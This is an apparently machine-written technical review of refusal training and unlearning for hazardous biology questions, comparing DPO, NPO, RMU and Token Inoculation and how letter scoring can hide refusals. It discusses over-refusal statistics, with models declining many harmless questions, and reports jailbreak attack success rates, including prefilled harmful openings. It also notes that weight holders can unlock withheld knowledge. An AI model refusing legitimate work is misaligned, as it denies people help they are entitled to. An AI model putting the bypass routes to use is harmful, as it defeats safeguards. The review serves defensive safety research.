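Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, left the data alone and multiplied the rejected term by a number *f* slightly below 1:

loss = −log σ(β[Δ(declining) − *f* · Δ(hazardous)])

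Under ordinary DPO, if both answers lose 10 nats of log-probability, the margin and the loss stay the same. With *f* = 0.9 and β = 0.1, the same fall reduces the margin by 0.1 × (10 − 9) = 0.1, which raises the loss. Setting *f* below 1 also weakens the push against the rejected answer. Yang and colleagues show that lowering *f* makes the preferred answer more likely but tends to narrow the gap between the two answers, and they recommend values close to 1.

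On general chat data, the method with *f* = 0.95 gave a perplexity of 4.5 on the preferred replies, against 19.0 for ordinary DPO. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. With *f* = 1.05, however, Llama 3-8B soon produced unreadable text.

DPO-Shift worked less well in Mouiche and Bahi's tests. On Pythia-410M, the preferred replies lost 10.6 nats with DPO-Shift, only slightly less than the 11.9 they lost with ordinary DPO. Mouiche and Bahi's own method weakens the downward push on the rejected reply only when that reply is already very unlikely. The hazardous answer in the worked example reaches that point long before it has lost 30 nats. With this change, the preferred replies gained about 1.2 nats, and unrelated replies lost between 1.4 and 3.9 nats instead of 27.6. The gap between preferred and rejected replies widened by about 8.5 to 8.9 nats instead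 of 14.5.

None of these experiments used hazardous questions with "I don't know" as the preferred answer. They do suggest an easy check for developers, which is to log the probabilities of the two answers separately. The loss or the margin alone would look fine in all the bad cases above.

### Splitting the objective in two

*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that DPO is poorly suited to teaching refusals, even when the pairs are good, because its gradient has two faults.

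In preference tuning, the training signal fades as the refusal gains on the harmful answer. Once the refusal's score has risen by *C* more than the harmful answer's, the effective learning rate is at most about e^(−β*C*). This limit depends only on that gap, so learning to refuse slows down even if the refusal is still unlikely. In supervised refusal training, the signal weakens only as the refusal itself becomes probable.

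The second fault is that DPO has no term that penalises replies outside the training pair. An update meant to make the refusal more likely or the harmful answer less likely may also make unrelated replies more likely. If those replies gain enough probability, the refusal becomes less likely. Users can phrase a request in endless ways, so the training pairs will never cover most of what the model might say.

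Zhao and colleagues use separate losses to teach refusal and to suppress harmful answers. The first is supervised refusal training in which a refusal often follows the beginning of a harmful reply, much like the safety recovery examples that Qi and colleagues used. The second is NPO, applied to the harmful answer. A retain term protects general ability. A weighted version gives more weight to refusal words such as "cannot", which the researchers find by looking for tokens that a safety-tuned model, for instance one trained with DPO, favours much more than the reference model does.

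The methods were compared on Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The first three rows of the table show how often attacks on Llama succeeded, so lower is better.

| Llama-3-8B | Original | Refusal training | DPO | Dual objective | Weighted dual objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply already begun harmfully | 54.7% | 7.1% | 21.0% | 5.5% | 3.4% |
| Automated search for a jailbreak | 30.7% | 14.3% | 13.3% | 9.3% | 9.3% |
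| Conversation over several turns | 52.1% | 51.1% | 52.1% | 48.9% | 44.7% |
| Harmless questions refused | 40.9% | 39.6% | 45.6% | 40.7% | 44.0% |
| Commonsense test score | 57.7% | 56.4% | 56.4% | 56.5% | 57.3% |

The dual objective beats DPO on every attack in the table, but most of its advantage in the first row comes from its refusal training, which alone lowers the attack success rate to 7.1%. Adding NPO lowers it by another 1.6 points. NPO seems to help more against the automated search, where the rate falls from 14.3% to 9.3%. No method worked well on Llama against multi-turn conversations, perhaps because the refusal training contained no long conversations.

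Zhao and colleagues also found that, after a harmful opening, the DPO model gave the words of a refusal a lower probability than the original model did. This is the closest real counterpart to the worked example, because the training pairs set a refusal against a harmful reply. DPO still made the model safer, since harmful text also became less likely. However, the tests used general harmful requests and two fairly small models, and they didn't measure whether the models retained particular hazardous facts.

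### Refusal training, DPO and NPO compared

NPO's loss is what remains of DPO's after deleting the declining answer:

loss = −(2/β) · log σ(−β · Δ(hazardous))

In the worked example, deleting the preferred answer's term changes little because DPO was already behaving almost like NPO. The fall in the hazardous answer's probability adds 3.0 to DPO's margin, while the declining answer, though labelled "preferred", subtracts 0.2.

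Zhang and colleagues give an exact weight for how NPO's push fades. The weight starts at 1 and drops to about 0.09 after the worked example's 30-nat fall. In a simple mathematical setting, they proved that the model's distance from its starting point grows linearly with the number of training steps when training is simply reversed, but only logarithmically under NPO. As β approaches zero, the weight stays at 1 and NPO becomes the same as reversed training.

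| | Refusal training | DPO | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push on the declining answer | Up | Up, relative to the hazardous answer | None |
| Push on the hazardous answer | None directly | Down | Down |
| Signal fades when | The declining answer is likely | The gap is wide | The hazardous answer is unlikely |
| What the model should say | Specified | Specified, but not guaranteed | Unspecified |

NPO gives the model no target answer, and this affects its output. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, applied twelve methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with hazardous biology as the forget set, then asked WMDP questions without the answer options. The correct answer appeared in 70% of the original model's replies, 24% after DPO and 2% after NPO. NPO did much better than DPO on this measure, but one of its replies was a meaningless string repeated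 over and over, and it did considerably worse than RMU on free-text tests of instruction following and school mathematics. DPO's scores on those tests stayed close to the original model's.

*Leak@k* (2025) added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", to the WMDP biology questions. The original model picked it 12.4% of the time and the NPO model 94.2%, although NPO has no term that rewards saying "I don't know". Making the hazardous answers less likely apparently left that option as the most likely of the five. When answering in free text, the NPO model often wrote gibberish.

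Refusal training is the simplest of the three methods, and the only one whose loss falls only when the declining answers, taken together, become more likely. However, it doesn't directly train against the hazardous answer. NPO suits a developer who wants that answer gone and can tolerate a model that sometimes responds with nonsense. It also withstands retraining on hazardous text better than DPO. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on invented authors, models trained using NPO with a retain term gave fluent but false answers about the authors they were trained to forget, while models given DPO or "I don't know" training tended to claim ignorance of common knowledge as well.

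DPO offers a bit of both, and with distinct pairs and a retain set it can leave a model that still writes normally, but it is weak as the only defence. In Lee and colleagues' comparison, DPO left a 14-billion-parameter model with 37.5% hazardous accuracy and a much lower MMLU average. The easiest improvement is to add a supervised term for the declining answer, which keeps raising that answer's probability when DPO's own effect on it fades.

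DPO may also be useful as a first step. Fan and colleagues ran it briefly before a stricter form of "I don't know" training that had badly damaged the model's general ability when used alone. With DPO first, the model kept more of that ability and the unlearning remained effective. They suggest that training on a relative preference moves the model gradually towards declining before the stricter loss trains it to give an exact phrase. This reverses the usual order, in which supervised training comes first, and they tried it with only one pair of methods.

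## Keeping general ability while hazardous questions are declined

A model trained to decline a few hundred hazardous questions usually declines some harmless ones too, and in bad cases most of them. Its MMLU score can then fall sharply even if it still has the knowledge that MMLU tests. Developers can limit the damage by changing the retain loss, the retain questions, the wording of the refusals, or what the model learns alongside them.

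### Why declining spreads

Hazardous and harmless questions on a subject share most of their vocabulary and much of their science. To measure the overlap in Qwen2.5-14B, Lee and colleagues recorded the model's internal activations just before it replied to hazardous biology questions from WMDP and harmless virology questions from MMLU. They then reduced the activations to two dimensions. The region that held 90% of the hazardous questions also held 43% of the virology questions. Reducing 5,120 dimensions to two may exaggerate the overlap. Still, after plain refusal training, the model refused both kinds of question at the same rate when they lay equally far along the main axis.

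The model may be able to tell harmful requests from harmless look-alikes in its earlier layers. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, plotted the activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat layer by layer. Activations for the two kinds of request were visibly separate at layer 13 of 32 but overlapped more and more in later layers.

They also explain how training on harmful requests can affect a harmless one that never appears with a refusal. Take a look-alike such as "How do I kill a Python process?" Let g(answer) be the gradient of the training loss if its target is a proper answer, g(refusal) the gradient if its target is a refusal, and g(harmful) the combined gradient from the harmful examples. After one small training step of size η on the harmful examples,

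change in log [p(refusal) / p(answer)] ≈ η · ⟨g(refusal) − g(answer), g(harmful)⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which measures how much two gradients point the same way. If the harmful gradient has a larger inner product with g(refusal) than with g(answer), each training step on harmful examples makes the model more likely to refuse the look-alike. Chen and colleagues found this imbalance in Llama-2-7B-Chat.

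The imbalance is likely because refusals are repetitive. Training a model to decline "Who wrote 'If'?" requires nearly the same change to the weights as training it to decline "Who wrote 'Ozymandias'?", so gradients from different forget questions add up. Correct answers all differ, so their gradients are more scattered.

### A retain loss that holds the template down

The ordinary retain loss rewards the right answer to each retain question but has no term for the declining template. Making the right answer more likely makes "I don't know" less likely, because probabilities add up to 1. But the gradient that lowers the template's first token is proportional to that token's current probability, so it is weak until the template has started to become likely.

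Yuan and colleagues saw the result on TOFU, where the model had to forget ten invented authors. After "I don't know" training with an ordinary retain term, the tokens of the right answers to retain questions still had an average probability of 0.74, but the model's replies scored only 0.01 out of 1 for word overlap with those answers. The model was saying it didn't know about nearly everyone, and the average probability again did not show the change in the opening words.

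Their remedy, the *answer-preservation loss*, compares the two possible replies to each retain question directly:

loss = −(1/β) · average of log σ(β · log [p(answer) / p(template)])

This has the same shape as DPO, with the real answer as the preferred reply, but needs no reference model. Its gradient pushes the answer's log-probability up and the template's down, both with the weight

W = 1 / (1 + [p(answer) / p(template)]^β)

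Yuan and colleagues set β to 0.1. If the answer is a million times more likely than the template, the ratio raised to the power 0.1 is about 4, and W is 0.2. W rises to 0.5 when the two are equally likely and to 0.8 when the template is a million times more likely. The loss therefore puts some pressure on the template from the start, and more as the template becomes more likely relative to the answer.

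On the same TOFU task, the new loss raised overlap on retain questions from 0.01 to 0.76, while overlap on forget questions stayed low, at 0.03. It also helped when Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained to say it didn't know about 20 real people. A combined score for questions about other people was 0.61 before training, zero after training with the ordinary retain term, and 0.53 after training with answer preservation.

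The new loss protected general ability less well on tasks less like the retain set. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of short factual questions, recovered only from 24.8% to 33.6%, compared with 51.1% before training. On a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, the score was lower with the new loss (27.1%) than with the old one (32.4%).

The loss also depends on having enough retain questions. When Yuan and colleagues removed 90% of the invented authors over nine rounds, the model kept answering questions about the remaining ones but lost its general knowledge in the last few rounds. Adding ordinary instructions to the shrinking retain set largely prevented this. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) still uses answer preservation as a baseline. The 2024 experiments covered only facts about people, which are easier to separate from other knowledge than hazardous biology is.

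### Five methods on five models

Lee and colleagues ran the broadest comparison on hazardous biology, applying five methods to five instruction-tuned models with three runs of each. One method, Token Inoculation, is their own. In it, the model also learns the hazardous answers behind a special marker. They tried several settings for every method and kept the one that best balanced safety and usefulness. Each cell below gives hazardous accuracy, then an MMLU average over biology, virology and the non-science subjects, both in per cent.

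| | Before training | Refusal training | DPO | NPO | RMU | Token Inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.2 / 79.7 | 1.9 / 47.9 | 37.5 / 44.9 | 44.8 / 50.3 | 22.9 / 72.7 | 17.9 / 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.8 / 75.8 | 1.8 / 42.1 | 54.8 / 66.9 | 55.6 / 61.2 | 33.5 / 69.0 | 26.4 / 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 64.6 / 63.9 | 5.0 / 42.2 | 28.9 / 46.4 | 45.7 / 57.1 | 28.0 / 56.0 | 17.4 / 49.8 |
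| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8 / 71.9 | 5.8 / 42.4 | 59.7 / 65.0 | 54.7 / 62.6 | 37.0 / 51.6 | 30.2 / 56.2 |
| Phi-4-14B | 75.8 / 73.2 | 7.5 / 59.5 | 57.2 / 76.0 | 18.7 / 16.8 | 29.7 / 52.0 | 22.1 / 74.1 |

Refusal training brought accuracy on hazardous questions below 8% for every model, but it also lowered MMLU scores by 14 to 34 points. DPO was less consistent. On Qwen2.5-14B it did badly on both measures. It kept most of the MMLU score on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama and raised the score on Phi-4, but accuracy on hazardous questions stayed above 50% for all three. A developer who looked only at MMLU would choose DPO for Phi-4 and get a model that still answers most of the hazardous questions correctly.

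The researchers define safety as the share of the original accuracy on hazardous questions that is lost, and utility as the share of the original accuracy on virology questions that remains. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, so a method that fails at one can't score well by excelling at the other. This table gives the average and standard deviation over three runs.

| | Refusal training | DPO | NPO | RMU | Token Inoculation |
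|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.42 ± 0.35 | 0.54 ± 0.12 | 0.51 ± 0.20 | 0.69 ± 0.01 | 0.83 ± 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 ± 0.11 | 0.35 ± 0.24 | 0.37 ± 0.05 | 0.63 ± 0.12 | 0.72 ± 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.57 ± 0.21 | 0.48 ± 0.15 | 0.44 ± 0.15 | 0.66 ± 0.02 | 0.73 ± 0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 ± 0.23 | 0.21 ± 0.36 | 0.38 ± 0.06 | 0.46 ± 0.26 | 0.64 ± 0.06 |
| Phi-4-14B | 0.76 ± 0.16 | 0.37 ± 0.14 | 0.42 ± 0.28 | 0.55 ± 0.15 | 0.79 ± 0.03 |

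The runs differ only in their random seed, so spreads this wide mean that the same recipe can produce a usable model with one seed and a poor one with another. The averages for refusal training are also unreliable. In a separate experiment in the same paper, refusal training averaged 0.64 on the 14B model and 0.26 on the 1.5B model, against 0.42 and 0.57 here. Token Inoculation has the highest average on every model, but its lead over refusal training on Phi-4 is well within the spread between runs.

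### Refusing to answer and losing the ability

A model's MMLU score falls whether it refuses a question or answers it wrongly. The open-ended version of the test separates the two. Lee and colleagues removed the answer options, had Qwen2.5-14B reply in prose, and used another language model to sort the replies. This test didn't include DPO.

| | Hazardous: right | Hazardous: refused | Virology: right | Virology: refused |
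|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.7% | 0.5% | 34.3% | 0% |
| Refusal training | 2.0% | 94.7% | 21.7% | 48.2% |
| RMU | 8.4% | 0.4% | 24.7% | 0% |
| NPO | 2.5% | 0% | 5.4% | 0% |
| Token Inoculation | 5.3% | 87.9% | 29.5% | 30.1% |

For refusal training, the combined score works out as follows:

safety = 1 − 2.0/42.7 = 0.95

utility = 21.7/34.3 = 0.63

combined score = 2 × 0.95 × 0.63 / (0.95 + 0.63) = 0.76

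RMU also scores 0.76, but the RMU model behaves quite differently from the refusal-trained one. The refusal-trained model attempted 51.8% of the virology questions and got 42% of those right, while the original model attempted all of them and got 34% right. The refusal-trained model may have attempted the easier questions, but there is no sign here that it has forgotten any virology. The RMU model attempted every question and was right less often than the original, so it has lost some ability.

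The difference also matters for safety, because a wrong answer in prose can still contain something dangerous. Three language models checked every reply to the hazardous questions for usable detail. Plain refusal training was safest by this measure, with at least one model flagging 3.5% of replies, compared with 6.9% for Token Inoculation, 13.8% for RMU, 16.9% for NPO and 45.0% for the original model.

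The multiple-choice test counts refusals as wrong answers, which is how refusal training got down to 1.9%, and this also puts unlearning at a disadvantage. A perfect unlearning method would remove all the hazardous knowledge from Qwen2.5-14B and leave its virology intact. The model would then guess at the hazardous questions and get 25% right, so its safety would be 1 − 25/79.2 = 0.68. With a utility of 1, its combined score would be 0.81, slightly below Token Inoculation's 0.83. The open-ended comparison is fairer, and Token Inoculation leads there as well, with 0.87.

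*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) gives another reason not to read a refusal as ignorance. It tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on the WMDP questions with and without the answer options. With options, the models refused almost no questions, even those they refused more than half the time without options. They were also about as accurate on the questions they often refused without options as on those they never refused. Training a model to refuse in prose can therefore leave its hazardous accuracy almost unchanged on a test that scores only the answer letter.

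### Teaching the model the answers it must refuse

Token Inoculation adds hazardous answers to the training. In the first stage, Lee and colleagues continue the model's pretraining on 5,000 documents from WMDP's biology forget corpus and 10,000 general ones. They put a special marker before the roughly 40% of sentences in the biology documents whose hazard score reaches a threshold. They exclude the marker from the loss so the model doesn't learn to write it.

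The second stage fine-tunes the model on the retain set and on 2,000 hazardous questions, each shown with the marker and then its answer. The training data also includes 500 of these questions without the marker, paired with refusals. In the Kipling example, the model learns to answer "Rudyard Kipling" after the marker and "I can't help with that" without it. The provider leaves the marker out in normal service, so the model refuses hazardous questions.

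Both stages help lower hazardous accuracy. With the second stage alone, it fell only to 36.9% on Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 17.9% for the full method. Marking too many sentences made the model worse at virology, while marking too few left it able to give more hazardous answers.

The proposed explanation is that a model has to represent what a question is asking for in order to answer it, so a refusal learned on the same question can depend on that representation as well as on the topic. Consistent with this, after Token Inoculation the model refused only about a third of the virology questions closest to the hazardous ones, but up to 100% of the hazardous questions at the same position.

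Lee and colleagues then tested the idea by making some of the marked answers wrong. They varied the share of correct answers from 30% to 100% in five steps, with five runs at each step, and measured

selectivity = 1 − (refusal rate on MMLU questions / refusal rate on hazardous questions)

A model that refuses both kinds of question equally often scores 0, and one that refuses only hazardous questions scores 1. With the open-ended virology figures, refusal training scores 0.49 and Token Inoculation scores 0.66. Across 24 runs, models that kept more hazardous knowledge behind the marker tended to be more selective, with a rank correlation of 0.54. In a smaller experiment with answers several sentences long, the correlation was 0.68.

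This is decent evidence but not proof. A correlation of 0.54 leaves much of the variation unexplained, and the researchers had excluded one run because of its refusal rates. False answers may also harm training in ways other than reducing the model's knowledge. Still, the evidence casts doubt on the usual assumption that a model with less knowledge is safer, in the case of a model that must tell neighbouring questions apart.

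However, the model keeps all the knowledge it is supposed to withhold. A customer who can only send messages gains nothing by typing the marker, because the model learned to respond to it only at the start of its own reply. On Qwen2.5-14B, typing it raised the refusal rate slightly, from 86.3% to 88.8%. But anyone who has the weights can put the marker anywhere, including there. The method is therefore only for providers who keep their weights private, and the researchers say that an open release would need other defences as well.

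### Retain questions close to the boundary

The comparison may also understate how well plain refusal training can work, because the retain set for biology contained no harmless virology. A model trained on virology-like questions paired only with refusals is likely to refuse the harmless ones too.

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, show how much such gaps matter. In one task, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had to forget the 1986 Challenger disaster but remember everything else, including other facts about the space shuttle. When the retain set covered related topics but not the shuttle, accuracy on those other facts fell from 44% to zero under four of six methods, and to 12% and 16% under the other two. Some models also did worse on unrelated questions that contained the word "Challenger", such as the depth of the Challenger Deep, part of an ocean trench.

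They then built a retain set with questions at graded distances from the disaster, questions with the same form ("How many seconds after the starting gun did Usain Bolt finish the 100m?") and questions with the same words. This raised average accuracy on the retain questions for five of the six methods. The cruder methods gained most. One rose from 23.8% to 45.2%, compared with 51.1% for the original model.

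The paper's own method, JensUn++, trains the model to say that it can't verify the information. It gives half of the retain loss's weight to the first token of each answer, where the model would start to decline, and is designed to keep the model's whole next-token distribution close to the original. After the model was trained to forget four topics in turn, it revealed 3% of the targeted facts, down from 95%. Accuracy on the nearest retain questions fell from 44.0% to 38.7%, while four rival methods reduced it to between 17% and 31%.

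MMLU scores would have shown almost none of this damage, since no method changed them by as much as one point. Hazardous biology is harder because nobody can reduce it to 25 facts, the way Peleg and colleagues did for each of their topics.

Xue and colleagues made matched retain questions by removing the harmful part from each forget question, which is an easy way to get examples near the boundary between harmful and harmless questions. With the closest matches, the model refused 21% of ordinary chat requests and complied with 8% of harmful ones. When they used looser paraphrases instead, it refused 55% to 60% of ordinary requests but complied with only about 4% of harmful ones. Some of the gain in helpfulness from closer matches therefore comes at the expense of safety.

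The benefit also appears in reinforcement learning. Xue and colleagues trained a model this way, with a fixed rule that rewarded safe behaviour. Refusals of harmless requests on one benchmark rose from 10% to 67% with general retain data, but only to 18% with matched questions. Compliance with a separate set of harmful requests fell from 85% to 0.3% with general retain data and to 10% with matched questions.

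### Less uniform refusals

Varying the wording of refusals should help if repetition makes them spread to harmless questions. Kim and Kim's tests on Llama-3.1-8B suggest that much of this spread comes from the fixed opening itself. The model answered 65% of harmless but alarming-sounding questions with the reasons alone, but only 45% when every reason began with "Thank you for asking!", a phrase unrelated to refusing. Using 15 different refusal statements before the reasons gave 55%, compared with 40% for the usual stock refusal.

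In another experiment, they added the stock refusal only to training examples that contained a particular word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions about shooting, down from 88%. Its answers to questions containing "drug", "kill" or "steal" hardly changed. The model answered fewer harmless questions about money whichever word they chose, so not all of the decline depends on the word.

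Training on reasons alone had little effect on general ability. The average over six tests fell by 0.8 points on Llama and rose by 0.6 on Mistral-7B, although MMLU alone moved by 4 to 6 points in opposite directions. Resistance to jailbreaks was about the same with and without the stock statement. For a developer who is already writing refusals, training on reasons alone is probably the easiest improvement to make.

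### Changing the training updates

Chen and colleagues turn their gradient analysis into a training method called GOAL. It finds the ten directions that account for most of the gradient from harmful examples, then removes those directions from the updates for harmless look-alikes. A second loss pushes the model's internal representations of harmful and look-alike requests apart. GOAL leaves the updates for harmful examples unchanged, so the pull towards refusal in the equation above remains. It only stops the updates for look-alikes from adding to that pull.

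They trained each model on 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary ones and 100 look-alikes, and compared GOAL with plain supervised fine-tuning on the same kind of data. The table shows the share of questions each model answered on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless questions that even strong models tend to refuse.

| | Before training | Plain fine-tuning | GOAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 26.5% | 66.0% | 77.0% |
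| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 20.0% | 59.0% | 73.0% |
| Gemma-7B-it | 62.3% | 58.1% | 70.1% |

Scores for handling harmful requests safely stayed at 96% or more with GOAL, and general ability hardly changed. On the two Llama models, however, plain fine-tuning produced most of the gain, so the look-alike examples matter more there than the gradient surgery. Some of the look-alikes in training came from OR-Bench-Hard, though the test used different questions. On OKTest, which was not used in training, Llama-2-7B-Chat went from 76% to 92% with plain fine-tuning and to 97% with GOAL. These are old models, and the Llama ones refused unusually often, so they had more room to improve than a current model would.

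Before safety training, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* trains the model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that look similar. When Chen and colleagues tested this method on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model answered 73% of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard but lost nearly 3 points on MMLU.

*SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models that reason before they reply. When a harmless question resembles a hazardous one, the model earns a reward for reasoning about the question's safety, concluding that it is harmless and then answering it. None of these methods would help if a separate classifier blocked the question before it reached the model.

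## Measuring whether hazardous knowledge is still there

Refusal training left accuracy on WMDP's biology questions at 64.8% in one experiment and cut it to 1.9% in another. Part of the difference comes from how the researchers scored the models' outputs.

### One question, three verdicts

Suppose a developer has used four-option questions to train a model to refuse to say who wrote which poem. The developer then asks "Who wrote the poem 'If'?", with the options A. Thomas Hardy, B. Rudyard Kipling, C. Alfred Tennyson and D. W. B. Yeats. These are invented probabilities for the first token of the reply:

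| First token | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| "I", as in "I can't help with that" | almost 0 | 0.90 |

*Letter scoring*, the usual rule for WMDP, counts only the letters A to D as possible answers. For example, if the correct answer is B and the rule selects B, the model gets the question right and appears to know the answer.

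*Text scoring* shows the model the answer options, has it write a reply, and looks for a choice in that reply. If the model refuses, for example by writing "I can't help with that", many tests count the reply as a wrong answer.

*Open scoring* removes the options and grades a free answer. The model might no longer refuse, because a refusal learned on four-option questions may not carry over. It might instead wrongly answer "Alfred Tennyson", because recalling a name is harder than recognising it, and so appear not to know. Before any safety training, the Qwen2.5-14B model that Lee and colleagues used got 79.2% of hazardous biology questions right with options and 42.7% without. Lucky guesses explain only some of that gap, since a score of 79.2% corresponds to knowing about 72% of the answers once guessing is accounted for.

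Letter scoring is blind to refusals for a simple mathematical reason. A model gives each possible token *t* a score *s*, and the token's probability is

p(*t*) = e^(*s*(*t*)) / (sum of e^*s* over all tokens)

Raising the score of "I" increases the sum, which shrinks the probabilities of A, B, C and D by the same factor, ten in the table. B is still three times as likely as A, so it is still the answer under letter scoring. If refusal training did nothing except raise the score of "I", letter accuracy could not change, even if the model refused every question.

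Letter scoring can also make knowledge seem to vanish. B is three times as likely as A, a lead of 1.1 nats. If training lowered B's score by slightly more than 1.1 nats, A would become the most likely letter and the model would get the question wrong, though it might still name Kipling if asked in another way.

### How far apart the scores are in practice

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared scoring MMLU answers by the letter with the highest first-token probability and by the choice in the written reply. The two differed on 51.4% of questions for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 13.2% for the 70-billion-parameter version. The smaller model scored 34.9% by letter and 41.0% by written reply, because it often began with a phrase such as "Sure", which made its first-token probabilities a poor guide to the answer that followed.

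The error went the other way on MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject. The same model refused every question in it, although the questions are harmless, so it failed the whole subject under text scoring but still received credit under letter scoring.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the model. *Look at the Text* (2024) gives MMLU scores of 30.2% by letter and 50.8% by text for an instruction-tuned Gemma-7B, but 53.2% and 53.6% for a Mistral-7B model. It also depends on the prompt. When Wang and colleagues showed Llama-2-70B-Chat an example whose answer happened to be C, its answers to opinion questions were C about 85% of the time when scored by letter, but its written answers were spread much more evenly.

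Research on unlearning still relies on letter scoring. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026), for instance, defines WMDP accuracy by the option the model rates most likely and treats it as a measure of whether a model "has truly forgotten" the material. In the *Leak@k* test with an added "I don't know" option, a model treated with RMU chose that option 62.5% of the time, about five times as often as the original model. This suggests one reason for caution about letter scoring, because the ordinary four-option test would have recorded a letter from A to D in all those cases.

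Letter scores can also hide damage to general ability. Fan and colleagues applied NPO and RMU separately to Qwen2.5-14B. The two resulting models had similar letter accuracy on hazardous questions (36% for NPO and 32% for RMU) and similar MMLU scores (72% and 76%). On school maths problems, which require a written solution, the RMU model got 90% right and the NPO model got none right. In a smaller model, they found that NPO had lowered the scores of all four letters to similarly low values, so the highest-scoring letter meant very little.

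Open scoring also has a weakness, because a person or program has to grade the answers. Fan and colleagues used three automatic graders to check whether replies contained the correct answer. The graders gave the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores of 70%, 72% and 62%, so the choice of grader could change a score by ten points. They agreed much more closely on which methods left the model giving more correct answers.

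Open scoring can also miss wrong answers that contain something dangerous. Lee and colleagues chose 142 biology questions whose correct answers contained usable hazardous detail. The original model got 25.4% of them right, but the judging models flagged 88.7% of its replies as hazardous. After RMU, 9.9% of the replies were right and 38.7% were flagged, though the judges may flag too readily.

### Why a request for a letter suppresses refusal

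Text scoring can record a refusal, but a model may stop refusing when it must pick an option. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, a November 2026 study, looks for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Neither model had extra training on WMDP topics, so their refusals came from ordinary safety tuning.

The researchers removed the options from all 3,668 WMDP questions and reworded the 830 that no longer made sense. They sampled ten replies to each question from Llama and eight from Qwen. Llama refused in about 10% of its replies and Qwen in about 1.3%. Then they restored the options, told the models to output only a letter, and took the most likely token from the whole vocabulary so that refusals could appear.

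Almost none did, even on questions Llama had refused in at least six of its ten open replies. Llama was about as accurate on these questions as on those it had never refused, and more accurate in some subject areas.

#### When the letter appears

To follow the choice through the model, the researchers used a *tuned lens*, a tool that turns the activations at each layer into a prediction of the next token. They tracked the correct letter and the token that usually opens a refusal. For Llama that token is "I", which began 99.5% of its refusals and only 1.7% of its other replies.

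| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct letter becomes likely (options shown) | layers 15–18 | layers 22–25 |
| Refusal opening becomes likely (open question) | layers 11–25 | layers 16–35 |

When a question comes with answer options, the probability of the correct letter jumps within a few layers, and the probability of the refusal token stays near zero throughout. Without options, the refusal token's probability rises slowly over many layers. This rise starts a few layers earlier than the letter's jump, but it is only partly complete by the layer where the jump ends.

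This account also fits a second measurement, which compared each question's activations with the model's refusal direction. At layer 11 of Llama, the questions it usually refused had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with that direction when they were open-ended. As multiple choice, they scored only about 0.035, close to the score of about 0.03 for harmless questions. Openly harmful requests scored about 0.34.

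#### Trying to bring the refusals back

To test whether picking a letter suppresses refusal, which timing alone can't show, the researchers switched off the ten attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that contributed most to the letters' scores in Llama. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of the refusal opening rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers had little effect.

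This is better evidence than the timing, but the effect is small. Even with the heads switched off, the correct letter was about 13 times as likely as a refusal. Some of the rise may occur simply because probabilities sum to one, so making the letters less likely makes other openings more likely. The heads are also in layers 24 to 31, well after the letter first becomes likely, so they probably pass on a choice made in earlier layers.

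The most useful result for anyone designing a test is that refusal depends heavily on how the prompt tells the model to answer. The researchers took 154 questions that Llama usually refused as open questions but answered correctly as multiple choice. When the prompt showed the options but gave no instruction about format, the refusal opening still had a probability of about 0.5. Adding an instruction to reply with only a letter cut that to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. Merely describing the task as multiple choice had much less effect. Two laboratories using text scoring with the same questions and options could therefore find very different refusal rates because only one asked for a bare letter.

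Qwen responded to the instruction in the same way, but the internal evidence is much weaker. Its activations barely aligned with the refusal direction in either format, and the comparison used 40 refused questions that it got right and 27 that it got wrong. Switching off its letter heads had little effect on the letter and didn't bring refusals back. The behaviour changes in both models, but the proposed mechanism has causal support only in Llama. Both models are small, and the researchers don't know whether larger ones work the same way.

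### Refusal training that changed nothing

*DUET* (Zhong, Yang and Zhu, 2026) gives the clearest example of refusal training leaving accuracy on hazardous questions unchanged. The paper proposes a method of the same name and compares it with refusal training and other methods. DUET prompts a copy of the model to refuse a topic, then trains the original to reproduce the copy's scores for the most likely first tokens without the prompt.

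The biology test used 200 harmful questions produced from WMDP's source documents and paired with refusals, plus a retain set of 100 harmless questions with answers. The cybersecurity test was set up the same way, also with 200 questions. The base model was Zephyr-7B.

| | Biology: hazardous accuracy | Biology: MMLU | Cybersecurity: hazardous accuracy | Cybersecurity: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
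| Before training | 63.7% | 58.1% | 43.7% | 58.1% |
| Refusal training | 64.8% | 60.4% | 40.9% | 60.6% |
| RMU with retain data | 31.9% | 57.2% | 26.9% | 57.8% |
| DUET | 29.4% | 60.6% | 26.6% | 60.7% |

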